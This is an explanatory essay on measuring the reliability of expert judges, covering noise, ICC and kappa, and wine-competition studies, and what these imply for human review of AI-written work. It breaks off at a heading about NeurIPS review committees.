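# How reliable expert judges are, and what this implies for expert oversight of AI work

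## What makes an expert's judgement reliable, and how reliability is measured

People usually rely on experts to check work that has no answer key. Journal editors send manuscripts to referees, hospitals ask for second opinions, funding agencies use review panels, and AI developers hire lawyers, doctors and scientists to grade what their systems write. Psychologists and statisticians have studied such judgements for more than a century, and much of their research measures how often the same piece of work receives the same verdict.

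Suppose a company asks an AI system whether it can end a supply contract early without paying damages, and the system writes an eight-page legal memo concluding that it can. The company could test a computer program by running it, but it has no comparable test for the memo. Following the advice without being sued would not show that the advice was sound, and the memo may have been the best reading of the law at the time even if the company loses in court. So the company asks two contract lawyers to review the memo. One thinks it is ready to use. The other thinks it misreads the termination clause and would reject it.

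The company now knows that its lawyers disagree, but not why. One of them may be mistaken, or one may be strict and reject most memos. Perhaps the second lawyer read this memo late on a Friday and would have passed it on Monday.

Plenty of professional work is like this. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of the medical literature, gives the example of a doctor who judges one treatment likely to work better than another. Nobody can observe the same patient under both. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) surveys earlier studies and reports that the scores two reviewers give the same grant proposal often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

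### Repeat reliability, agreement and accuracy

Repeat reliability, agreement between experts and accuracy are easy to confuse. Repeat reliability is how closely an expert's second judgement of an item matches the first. The best way to measure it is with a blind duplicate, an item the expert sees again without knowing it is a repeat. Agreement between experts is how closely different people's independent judgements of the same items match. Accuracy is how often a judgement matches a correct answer that somebody knows independently. Measuring it requires a known-answer test, in which the organisers have the answer and the expert does not. For the legal memo, the company could measure repeat reliability and agreement right away, but it has no obvious way to measure accuracy.

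Repeat reliability still puts a limit on accuracy. If a lawyer passes a memo in March and rejects the identical memo in April, at least one of those verdicts is wrong, and nobody needs to know which. Suppose this happens with 20 memos out of 100. The lawyer has given 200 verdicts and at least 20 of them are wrong, an error rate of 10% or more. The true rate could be far higher, because the lawyer may have been wrong both times on some of the other 80. The same arithmetic works for two lawyers who disagree. Olivier Sibony, a professor of strategy, makes the point about doctors in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview: when two of them give different diagnoses, one at least must be mistaken. (This assumes that the question has one right answer, which in law is sometimes the very thing in dispute.)

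For scores, as opposed to yes-or-no verdicts, the limit comes from a formula of the psychologist Charles Spearman, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* sets out:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Because the correct scores contain no noise, an expert's scores can correlate with them at no more than the square root of the expert's repeat reliability. An expert with a repeat reliability of 0.81 can reach a correlation of 0.9 at best. With a repeat reliability of 0.5 the ceiling is 0.71, and with 0.25 it is 0.5. Experts reach the ceiling only if their scores, noise aside, would track the correct ones perfectly. Real experts will usually fall below it, since a mistake that someone makes every time raises repeat reliability without improving accuracy.

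*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* argues that low agreement among reviewers limits how well any outside system can match them. That is right, but the limit is the square root of the correlation between reviewers, which is higher than the correlation itself. If two reviewers correlate at 0.3, a flawless grader would correlate with either of them at about 0.55. An AI grader can therefore match a human reviewer better than a second human does. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) repeats other researchers' similar warning against treating human agreement as a hard ceiling for machines.

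Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose both lawyers had passed the memo, but both had learned contract law before a court overturned the case on which the memo rests. They would agree again next month, and they would both still be wrong. This is bias, or error in a consistent direction, and asking more lawyers with the same training and the same bias will not reveal it. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*, a paper on court judges, gives the general rule that noise is evidence of error, but a lack of noise does not show that there is no error. In the extreme case, a lawyer who gives every memo 7 out of 10 is perfectly consistent, but the scores are worthless because a useful judge also has to give different scores to different work.

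### Level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised this subject in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same thing. In one study they cite, 208 judges read the same 16 invented criminal cases. All of them recommended prison in only three cases. In one case the average recommended sentence was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

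Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others across the board. Pattern noise arises because judges differ in what they are harsh about, so one who is severe in general may go easy on white-collar crime. Occasion noise is the variation in a single judge from one day to the next, with mood, fatigue or the weather.

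One small table can show all three. The invented scores below have a row for each judge and a column for each case, the layout used in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024). Three lawyers mark four memos out of 10, and a month later one of them marks blind duplicates.

| | Memo 1 | Memo 2 | Memo 3 | Memo 4 | Average |
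|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Lawyer B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Lawyer C | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of the three | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lawyer C, a month later | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Lawyers A and B rank the memos in the same order, but B scores each one two points lower. This is pure level noise, and with a pass mark of 5 it means that A accepts three memos and B accepts one. Lawyer C shows pattern noise, being neither harsh nor lenient on average but preferring memo 2 to memo 1, perhaps because C cares more about practical advice than about citations. The bottom row shows occasion noise, since each of C's scores has changed by a point although the memos are the same.

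*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article applying the book to radiation oncology, gives its equation for adding the parts up:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise here means all the variation between judges who look at the same item. In the table, squaring each first-round score's distance from its memo's average and then averaging the twelve results gives 1.67. The spread of the lawyers' own averages (6, 4 and 5) accounts for 0.67 of that, and the remaining 1.00 is pattern noise, which includes occasion noise. After a single round of marking, nobody can tell whether C's unusual scores reflect stable preferences among the memos or how C happened to judge that day. Only a repeat test can separate the two.

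A second equation brings in bias. If total error means the average squared distance from the correct score, then:

total error = bias² + noise²

Suppose every memo deserved one point less than the lawyers' average for it. The bias would be 1 and the total error 1 + 1.67 = 2.67. Averaging over more lawyers would reduce the 1.67 but not the 1.

An organisation can estimate the noise term without knowing the correct answers. It gives the same case to many of its staff and compares their answers, a procedure that Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts identical accounts for one company and asked each to value it. On average, any two valuations differed by 44%, and the firm's leaders had been unaware of this. Kejriwal and colleagues ran a noise audit on the human labels that AI researchers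 use to test machines for common sense, and found noise that shifted their estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than four percent.

### Correlation, ICC and kappa

Studies of experts rarely report noise in the book's units. They mostly report one of three statistics.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the table, C's two rounds of marking correlate at 0.85, which is C's repeat reliability. A and C correlate at 0.36. A and B correlate at exactly 1, even though they disagree about whether memos 2 and 3 should pass. As James warns, a constant gap between two raters doesn't change the correlation, so it can be high even when there is a lot of level noise.

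The intraclass correlation (ICC) is stricter. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. *Intraclass correlation*, an introduction to the statistic, defines it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, where variance measures spread as an average squared distance from the mean. The calculation for the first three rows of the table is as follows.

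1. The memo averages (7, 6, 4, 3) lie around an overall average of 5. Their squared distances from it add up to 10. Multiply by three, since three lawyers stand behind each average, and divide by three, one less than the number of memos. The result is 10.
2. Within the memos, the squared distances of the scores from their memo's average add up to 20. Divide by 8 (twelve scores minus four averages) to get 2.5. This is the variance due to the lawyers.
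3. Noise alone would make the memo averages differ somewhat, so subtract it: (10 − 2.5) / 3 = 2.5. This is the variance due to the memos.
4. ICC = 2.5 / (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.50.

So half of the variation in a single lawyer's score reflects the memo, and half reflects who read it and when. The ICC has several versions, so two studies can report different ICCs for equally good judges. One version ignores differences in harshness and measures only consistency, and it gives 0.57 for the same scores. Another applies to the average score of a panel, meaning several experts whose judgements of an item are combined into one result. This ICC is higher than the one for a single expert's score, by an amount that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

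By a common rule of thumb in psychology, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.59 is fair, 0.6 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or above is excellent. These cut-offs are conventions, and no decision follows directly from them. Bartoš and Martinková (2022) show in *Assessing quality of selection procedures* that, when quality and error both follow bell curves, the ICC and the proportion of candidates selected can be used to calculate how many of those selected were not among the best. The result is a lower bound, because any bias in the scores adds further mistakes.

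Many experts give verdicts rather than scores, and the obvious way to measure their reliability is the percentage of items on which two of them agree. This percentage is very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two lawyers each mark 100 memos pass or fail, and each passes 90. They both pass 82, both fail 2, and disagree on the other 16, so they agree on 84%. If each had passed 90% of the memos at random, without reading them, they would on average have both passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both failed 1% (0.1 × 0.1). That is 82% agreement, only two percentage points less than when they read the memos.

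Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing at the same rates would produce. If each lawyer had passed only half the memos, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. The low kappa matches what the company cares about, since both lawyers rejected only two of the 18 memos that at least one of them rejected.

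Statisticians criticise kappa because it can be very low for raters who agree on nearly everything, simply because failures are rare. James lists alternatives that are more stable in such cases. For other designs, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, and Krippendorff's alpha handles many raters and missing judgements. It helps to see the raw counts alongside any of these measures.

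### When the items are close in quality

An ICC depends on both the judges and the items they score, so it can fall sharply when the items change, even if the judges stay the same. If we keep only memos 1 and 2, the two best in the table, the ICC calculation gives zero, although no score has changed. These memos average 7 and 6, and the lawyers' scores for each are spread over four points. Real quality differences form the numerator of the ICC, and the two weak memos supplied most of them.

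This has caused confusion in research on grant review. In 2018 Pier and colleagues had reviewers score 25 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all of which the NIH had funded and which came from roughly the top fifth of what it receives. They found an ICC of zero, and other writers cited the result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed 2,076 NIH applications across the whole range of quality and found an ICC of 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they discarded the lowest-rated applications until fewer than about 69% remained, the estimate fell to exactly zero.

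Part of that fall comes from their method, because they ranked the applications by the same scores they then analysed. Narrowing the range this way removes variation due to luck as well as differences in quality. They also show that with two or three reviewers per proposal, the standard calculation can return zero when the true value is somewhat higher. But the definition of the ICC implies a fall when proposals differ less in quality, whatever the data. Reviewers who cannot rank the funded proposals may still be able to tell them from the hopeless ones.

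The same caution applies to a much larger dataset on level and pattern noise. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings by 12,649 experts on H1 Connect, a platform where specialists recommend published biomedical papers as "good", "very good" or "exceptional". Differences in judges' harshness explained 26% of the variation in ratings, compared with 18% for differences between papers. When the analysis also allowed each judge to weigh attributes such as novelty or teaching value differently, judges accounted for 61% of the variation, most of it pattern noise, while papers and journals together accounted for 7%.

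The 61% is probably too high. Ward and colleagues report that their full model explains 42% of the variation by a standard measure, which is hard to reconcile with 61% for judges alone. The judges had also attached the attribute labels themselves. The simpler comparison of 26% with 18% is safer, though Ward and colleagues point out that it too comes from a narrow range, because experts on the platform choose which papers to recommend and the lowest grade is "good".

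When a company tests how reliably its lawyers judge AI-written memos, the ICC will depend on which memos it uses. A mixture of excellent and dreadful memos will produce a high ICC, which is little evidence of how the lawyers would handle a stack of competent ones. If the test uses only competent memos, the ICC will be low, even though the same lawyers might catch every dreadful memo. As AI systems improve and their output becomes more uniformly polished, reviewers will increasingly face work that varies little in quality, at least on the surface.

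### Why wine judges, authenticators and trade assessors

Direct evidence on experts who grade AI output is recent, so it helps to look at occupations with a longer record. Wine judges, authenticators of art and other valuables, and the assessors who certify tradespeople all vouch for quality that their customers cannot check. A shopper cannot tell whether a wine deserved its gold medal, a collector cannot tell a good forgery from an original, and few homeowners can tell whether the wiring behind a wall is safe.

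Researchers have also tested each of these groups to some degree, and their working conditions allow different kinds of test. A competition organiser can pour the same wine twice without telling the judges. Documents or laboratory analysis eventually settle where some disputed objects came from, and researchers can then check the authenticator's opinion against that finding. A second assessor can examine the same electrician. The work ranges from wine, where taste plays a large part, to trades with written standards, and a legal memo probably falls somewhere between. Written procedures do not make judgement fully reliable, however. The case outside business that most struck Sibony was fingerprint identification, which is a judgement with noise in it, though less than in most, and which the public had long thought infallible.

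## Blind repeat tests: do wine judges agree with themselves?

Blind repeat tests are much easier to arrange with wine than with legal memos, because a lawyer who sees the same memo twice in a month will probably recognise it. A steward can pour three glasses from one bottle, mix them in with other unlabelled glasses, and ask the judges to score them all. If a judge awards the three glasses a bronze, a silver and a gold, at least two of those medals are wrong.

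### The California State Fair

The best-known tests took place at the California State Fair's commercial wine competition. Robert Hodgson, an emeritus professor at Humboldt State University, analysed the results from 2005 to 2008 in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Each year, 65 to 70 judges took part, in panels of four. Each panel received a flight (a set of wines tasted in one sitting) of 30 glasses. Four of the wines were each served three times from the same bottle. Hodgson used only the scores that judges gave before discussing the wines with their panel. The scores ran from 80 to 100 and corresponded to no award, bronze, silver or gold.

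In some ways this was an easy test. All three glasses came from one bottle, so differences between bottles played no part, and the judges tasted them in a single sitting, so their health and mood had little time to change. But tasting 30 wines in a row tires the palate, and a glass may taste different after a sweet wine than after a dry one. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (2023), by the consultant Jeffrey Bodington, lists carryover from the previous wine, palate fatigue, exposure to air and temperature among the reasons why scores for identical wines may differ. Some of the variation that Hodgson measured may therefore have come from changes in the wine or in the judges' sense of taste rather than from their judgement, though it affects a winemaker's chance of a medal either way.

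Hodgson found a pooled standard deviation of 3.6 points, which is roughly how far a judge's scores for one wine were from the average of those scores, across all judges and wines. That is a lot on a 20-point scale. The median gap between a judge's highest and lowest scores for the same wine was about 4 points.

Those two figures would be inconsistent if every judge were equally noisy on every wine. If the noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the median gap between the highest and lowest of three scores would be 5.7 points. Most sets of three scores were probably closer together than the standard deviation suggests, and a minority were very far apart. Large deviations have a disproportionate effect on a standard deviation because the calculation squares them.

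In the results people usually repeat, about 10% of the judges always kept their three scores for a wine within one medal group. Another 10% gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold, or even more widely.

### What the 10% figures mean

Both figures use each judge's worst result on the four wines, which is a harsh measure of consistency. The example below uses an invented judge and assumes that 84 points earn a bronze, 89 a silver and 94 a gold.

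| | First glass | Second glass | Third glass | Gap | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | None |
| Wine 2 | 85 | 87 | 86 | 2 | Bronze each time |
| Wine 3 | 90 | 93 | 90 | 3 | Silver each time |
| Wine 4 | 86 | 92 | 95 | 9 | Bronze, silver, gold |

The variances of the four rows are 0, 1, 3 and 21. Their average is 6.25, so the standard deviation is 2.5 points, well below the 3.6 at the fair. The judge's verdict never changed for three of the four wines, but wine 4 alone would put this judge among the least consistent 10%.

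We can roughly estimate how judges did on a single wine if we assume that all judges are equally consistent and that their results on different wines are independent. If the chance that a judge keeps all three glasses of one wine within a medal group is *p*, the chance of doing so for all four wines is *p*⁴. Setting *p*⁴ to 0.10 gives a *p* of 0.56. So we would expect only 10% of judges to succeed on all four wines even if judges succeeded on 56% of wines overall. Similarly, if 10% of judges go from bronze to gold on at least one of four wines, we would expect this to happen with only 2.6% of wines overall.

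This makes the judges look more consistent, but still not very consistent. A wine would have slightly more than a 50% chance of receiving the same medal all three times from the same judge in the same sitting.

Hodgson also reports that judges gave all three glasses exactly the same score in 18% of cases, mostly for wines they had rejected. Robert Ashton's 2012 review of research on wine judges restates this as the share of wines that received identical medals. That is a much easier standard to meet, since scores of 90, 91 and 92 might all mean silver. Ashton's version also fits badly with Hodgson's other results. If all judges were equally consistent and gave identical medals to only 18% of wines, about one judge in a thousand would do so for all four wines (0.18⁴), but Hodgson found that one in ten did.

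Hodgson concluded that judges are more consistent about the wines they dislike than about the wines they like. This may be because a serious fault, such as a smell of vinegar, is obvious every time. The scoring scale probably contributes too, because a wine given the lowest score can't score any lower when the judge tastes it again.

### Were some judges steadier than others?

Hodgson found almost no correlation (−0.01) between judges' consistency in 2005 and their consistency in 2006. A competition therefore could not have made its 2006 judging more reliable by inviting only the judges who were consistent in 2005.

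This does not prove that all the judges were equally good. Each judge's record for a year rests on only four wines, so luck affects it heavily. If about two thirds of the judges had true standard deviations between 2.7 and 4.5 points, and the noise in their scores followed a bell curve, their measured standard deviations in two successive years would correlate at only about 0.5. A correlation near zero suggests that the lasting differences were smaller than this, but occasional wild scores could have hidden them. In any case, a single year's test of this size is a poor way to choose judges.

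The fair continued its tests, and Hodgson studied them again with the statistician Jing Cao. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013), they assume that an expert should give similar awards to identical wines. They use several definitions of "similar", from stricter to looser, which differ in how many neighbouring awards a judge may give the same wine. For each definition, they calculate how likely a judge would be to meet it by luck.

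The test needs more than one wine because a judge could pass with one by luck. If a judge awards nothing, bronze, silver or gold at random, each with equal probability, the chance that three glasses of one wine all receive the same award is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If the test also accepts a mix of two neighbouring awards, the chance rises to 34%, so about a third of judges who were guessing would pass. With four wines, the chance of passing this looser test on all of them by luck falls to 1.4%.

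Hodgson and Cao applied their test to the competition's results, found that few judges passed, and questioned whether experts can give consistent evaluations in competitions at all. That goes rather far, because a judge who stays within the permitted range on 80% of wines is far from random but would pass a test that requires this on all four wines only 41% of the time. The more telling result is that long experience did not protect judges from failing, since many who failed had long careers in the wine industry. Training and accreditation might still make judges more consistent.

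Hodgson and Cao credit the competition's advisory board with keeping the tests going for a decade and letting them publish the results. They describe the study as the only one of its kind, which is also a limitation, because much of what people say about inconsistent wine judges is based on a single competition.

### Studies that measured correlations

Another weakness of medal counts is that a judge who gives every wine a silver would get a perfect result. To get a high correlation, a judge must give different scores to different wines and repeat those differences.

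We can't convert the State Fair's standard deviation of 3.6 points into a correlation between repeat scores without knowing how much the wines themselves varied. If the judge's long-run average scores for different wines also had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the correlation would be 0.5. If that standard deviation were only 2 points, the correlation would be 0.24. The ICC for grant proposals was pushed towards zero for the same reason, because the proposals were similar in quality.

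*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) is the largest study to report correlations. It used scores from 571 people who attended an advanced tasting course at the Australian Wine Research Institute over 15 years. Three quarters were winemakers, and the rest were traders, researchers and journalists. The organisers hid pairs of identical wines in large flights of familiar styles. The tasters knew their performance was being checked, but not which wines were part of the check. They scored overall quality out of 20 and could weight its different aspects as they liked.

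The average correlation between a taster's first and second scores was 0.45 for red wines and 0.35 for whites. By the square-root rule, a taster with these average correlations could correlate with correct scores, if such scores existed, at no more than 0.67 for reds and 0.59 for whites. About two thirds of the tasters showed statistically significant reliability with reds, and half did so with whites. "Significant" here means that luck was an unlikely explanation for the taster's correlation, which could still be low. The other tasters were not necessarily guessing, because modest skill is hard to detect from a limited number of repeats.

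Gawel and Godden also calculated two other measures, which gave better results. Most tasters were consistent by the absolute difference between their two scores, and the share of repeats that landed in the same quality category was moderate to very high. These results are compatible with the weaker ones, because many repeats will match by chance if most wines fall into one category, and small differences between scores can reflect a habit of using only part of the scale. Gawel and Godden checked for this habit and found that most tasters had spread out their scores and told the wines apart.

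They attribute the advantage of reds to colour. A deep red colour tends to go with stronger flavour and other qualities that tasters like, so the tasters may have used it as a visible clue. Colour looks the same on the second pour even when the palate is tired, so relying on it would improve repeat reliability. It might also improve accuracy, if colour tracks quality among the wines being tasted.

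The tasters in Gawel and Godden's study showed no systematic improvement or decline over the 15 years, but this compares different groups of course members, so it doesn't show whether individuals get better with practice. *Evaluation of Wine Quality Using a Small-Panel Hedonic Scaling Method* (Lawless and colleagues, 1997) provides some evidence that experience matters. It compared three panels of experienced wine judges with a panel of fine-wine consumers who had no special training, using 14 American Sauvignon Blancs. The consumers' scores were more variable and less reliable. The type of scale made little difference, as average liking scores correlated at 0.94 with average scores on a traditional 20-point quality scale. However, averages hide most of the noise in individual scores, so this correlation reveals little about a single judge.

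In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson compared the Californian and Australian results using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises wavering between neighbouring categories less than going from bronze to gold. He suggested that a judge should need a score of at least 0.7 to count as an expert. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either study reached it. Hodgson chose the cut-off himself, and more judges would pass a lower one. But the results were similar in two very different settings, a busy competition and a course where people were trying to prove their ability.

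### Wine compared with other professions

Ashton's 2012 review puts the average repeat reliability of wine judges at 0.50. It covers the studies by Gawel and Godden and by Lawless and colleagues, as well as earlier work by Brien and colleagues (1987). Gawel and Godden's averages are both below 0.50, so the other studies must have found higher ones. Ashton gives averages from 0.70 to 0.91 for six other professions.

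A repeat reliability of 0.50 means that half of the variation in a judge's scores is noise that would not recur. The share of noise is 30% at 0.70 and 9% at 0.91. At face value, even the least reliable of the other professions is considerably more reliable than wine judging.

There are good reasons to expect a gap. In many studies of professional judgement, participants work from a written case, so a doctor who reads that a patient has a temperature of 39 degrees sees the same number on the second reading. A wine judge has to detect the acidity and faults afresh in every glass and then decide how much they matter, and may do either differently the second time. Wine judges also get little feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a wine judge has no similar way to learn that a wine given a silver medal should have won gold.

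Some of the gap may come from how researchers ran the tests. People can remember a written case and repeat their earlier answer, which raises their repeat reliability without making their judgement steadier. One unlabelled glass out of 30 is much harder to remember. The patients in a medical study may also differ from one another more than the wines in a flight do.

In an earlier review of research on repeat reliability in other professions, Ashton (2000) called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Most of the studies came from four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. They differed greatly in design and quality, and average reliability depended on whether researchers repeated cases within one session or brought people back later. So it is plausible that wine judges are less consistent than other professionals, but the exact size of the gap is doubtful.

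At the State Fair, the judges tasted all three glasses of the same wine in one flight, so the test did not measure how much their scores vary from day to day. A judge who tasted the same wine in two different competitions might be even less consistent.

Some evidence also suggests that certain wine judges have a repeat reliability above 0.50. In results from the State Fair in 2019, Bodington found that most correlations between pairs of judges were between 0.3 and 0.7. By Spearman's formula, two judges who each have a repeat reliability of 0.5 should correlate at no more than 0.5, even if their tastes are identical. A pair that correlates at 0.7 would normally need reliabilities averaging at least 0.7. Some of the high correlations may be due to luck, and judges who taste the wines in the same order may share errors, but these seem unlikely to explain all of them.

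A legal memo, like a written medical case, is identical on every reading, and a reviewer can reread a difficult paragraph. But as in wine judging, the reviewer may never learn whether the verdict was right. Wine judges' results would probably give too pessimistic an estimate of legal reviewers' consistency, while the high figures from other professions may partly reflect experts remembering their earlier answers.

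### A score as one draw from many

*The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) found that judges rarely repeated themselves perfectly but placed identical wines closer together than chance would explain. It examined four tastings that included hidden repeats, with some of the data coming from the State Fair. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and about two thirds came within two ranks. This is a more moderate conclusion than that wine medals are random, which Hodgson's results might suggest.

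Judges' results need to be compared with chance, because someone who ranked eight glasses at random would still place two identical wines next to each other a quarter of the time. Bodington adds that the results depend on the judge's ability, how the organisers run the tasting and how different the repeated wine is from the others. A sweet wine among dry ones is easier to place consistently than one of eight similar Chardonnays.

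Bodington therefore treats a score as a random draw from the scores the judge might have given. Suppose that over many tastings a judge would give one wine an average of 91 and another an average of 95, and that the scores for each wine follow a bell curve with the State Fair's standard deviation of 3.6. With the invented gold threshold of 94, the weaker wine would win a gold in 20% of tastings, and the stronger one would miss out in 39%. Although the judge can tell the two wines apart on average, a single tasting of each would give the weaker one the higher score about 22% of the time.

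A single standard deviation for everyone is too simple. In his 2023 review, Bodington cites studies which found that the same judge can be more consistent on some wines than on others, and that some judges are more consistent than others on the same wine. This fits the State Fair results, which had many small gaps and a few very large ones.

A one-point difference may also matter more at some scores than at others. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, a wine earns bronze at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90. Bodington describes an analysis of 8,400 scores given under these rules, which found unusually many just below the medal thresholds. Judges appear to have the medals in mind when scoring. The difference between 84 and 85 may therefore mean much more to them than the difference between 86 and 87, but a standard deviation in points treats the two as equal.

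More recent analyses have mostly used ordinary competition scores, which are better suited to measuring agreement between judges than each judge's own consistency. In *Rate the Raters* (2021), Bodington used correlations to assess 54 judges at a commercial competition and could not distinguish the ratings of about 10% of them from random ones. In *A borversenybírálatok statisztikai elemzése* (2025), Harsányi, Illyésné Molnár and Zarándné Vámosi statistically analysed an international competition in Hungary. They described the jury members as fairly consistent and found that the time of day had no significant influence on the results. The time-of-day result makes it less likely that whole juries became harsher or kinder as the day went on, but individual judges could still have been inconsistent, because one judge's higher afternoon scores can cancel out another's lower ones.

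### Consistent but wrong

A judge who loves heavy oak could get a perfect result on a repeat test by giving the same oaky wine a gold medal three times, even if every other judge at the table rejected it.

Other biases, such as those caused by tasting order, do show up in repeat tests. If judges tend to favour whichever wine they taste first, a wine served first in a flight and again in twentieth place will score lower the second time, and the bias will appear as inconsistency. Bodington cites evidence that early wines in a sequence have an advantage, and that knowledgeable tasters are more prone to order effects than less knowledgeable ones. Some of what Hodgson recorded as noise could therefore be a bias that organisers might reduce by changing the order of the wines for each judge.

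A bias that affects every glass equally, by contrast, can make a judge look more reliable. In an experiment by Ashton that Bodington also describes, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. A judge with that prejudice who was given the same false label each time could mark the wine down on every pour and appear very reliable.

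Competitions hide the label, but they don't always hide other information about the wine. The State Fair's 2019 judging form listed each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol content and residual sugar beside the space for the score. A judge who dislikes a particular grape could see it listed and lower the score by the same amount every time. The details might also help the judge recognise a repeated wine.

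## Records of independent panels: do different juries reach the same verdict?

The organiser of a wine competition can test whether another jury would have reached the same verdict by sending the same wine to two juries that do not know of each other and comparing their decisions. Any differences reflect level, pattern and occasion noise combined. Juries should still agree better than single judges do, because some of their members' errors cancel out.

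Many wineries run a rough version of this test at their own expense, by entering the same wine in several competitions.

### Thirteen wine competitions

Hodgson, who owns a small winery, noticed that his wines won awards at some competitions and nothing at others. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009), he compared the 2003 results for more than 4,000 wines. The average correlation between two competitions' awards was only 0.11. Of the 375 wines that entered five competitions, 106 won a gold, 20 of those won a second, and 6 won a third.

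Awarding the golds by lottery would produce similar numbers. The 375 wines had 1,875 entries in total, and 132 of those, or 7%, won gold. If every entry had the same 7% chance, about 115 wines would win at least one gold and 16 would win at least two. Hodgson concluded that chance alone could explain the golds. But a lottery would produce only one or two triple winners, and there were six, so quality probably had some effect.

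Hodgson also found that of the 1,142 wines that entered more than three competitions and won gold in at least one, 957 (84%) won nothing in at least one other. This sounds worse than it is because it uses each wine's worst result, as the 10% figures from the State Fair did. Even with a 54% chance of a medal in each of the other three competitions, a wine that won gold in one of four would have an 84% chance of winning nothing in at least one.

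Whether 54% is impressive depends on how freely competitions award medals. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, report that the share of entries that win a medal ranges from 30% to 83% across five of the largest international competitions today.

The chairman of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest called Hodgson's conclusion "hogwash" in the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. Joe Roberts, a wine blogger, argued that a gold from a well-run contest means something but looks random when Hodgson pools it with results from other contests.

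Disagreement between competitions could have causes other than unreliable judges. Hodgson himself raised the possibility that the bottles wineries sent to different competitions were not alike. Judges also taste a wine alongside different wines in each flight, which can change how it tastes to them. Calculating a correlation also requires converting medals into numbers. Two wines just either side of the cutoff for gold end up a full step apart, while a poor silver and an excellent one count as equal. Losing this detail usually lowers a correlation.

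Competitions also set different score thresholds for medals. In De Nicolò and Dubois's comparison, 90 points earns a gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but a silver at the International Wine Challenge in London. This makes medals hard for shoppers to interpret, but it can't explain much of the low correlation, because a constant difference in strictness has little effect on a correlation.

In a blog post, *Are wine competitions reliable?*, Goode (2009) called Hodgson's conclusions "extremely discouraging" but, as a panel chair at the International Wine Challenge, doubted that they would apply there. Charles Metcalfe, the Challenge's co-chairman, wrote in the comments that its panels discuss every wine and that medal winners go through at least three tastings. These precautions may well help, but later tasters at the Challenge check earlier results, so their agreement does not show what a separate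 jury would have decided.

### Judges at the same table

The famous 1976 blind tasting in Paris avoids most of these complications because its judges tasted the same wines on the same day. The wine merchant Steven Spurrier asked a group of mostly French experts to compare Californian wines with Bordeaux and Burgundy. Californian wines came first among both the reds and the whites.

The judges agreed rather poorly. Later analyses of their scores put the ICC for a single judge at 0.22 for the reds and 0.36 for the whites. The average of nine judges would be much more reliable, at about 0.72 for the reds and 0.84 for the whites by the Spearman–Brown formula. A second jury might have put the reds in broadly the same order, but it could easily have chosen a different winner, because the top two finished very close.

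Ashton's 2012 review found an average correlation of 0.34 between wine judges, compared with averages from 0.37 to 0.75 in six other professions. Wine judges were further behind in repeat reliability, at 0.50 compared with at least 0.70 in the other professions.

This comparison suggests that professionals whose own judgments are consistent may still disagree with their colleagues. Spearman's formula estimates how closely two judges would agree without occasion noise by dividing their agreement by their repeat reliability. This gives 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68 for wine judges and at most 0.37 / 0.70 = 0.53 for the profession with an agreement of 0.37. Members of that profession seem to have larger lasting differences of opinion than wine judges, although the averages come from different studies and some of the repeat reliabilities may be too high.

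Ashton's figure also makes Hodgson's 0.11 look suspiciously low, because if single judges correlate at 0.34, the average scores of two juries of four should correlate at about 0.67. Judges' disagreements about identical glasses of wine are therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between the 13 competitions. Differences between bottles, the other wines in the flight and the way medals were converted into numbers probably mattered a good deal, and the wines may have been too similar in quality for any jury to separate. The 2003 records don't show how much each factor contributed.

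### Two committees at NeurIPS

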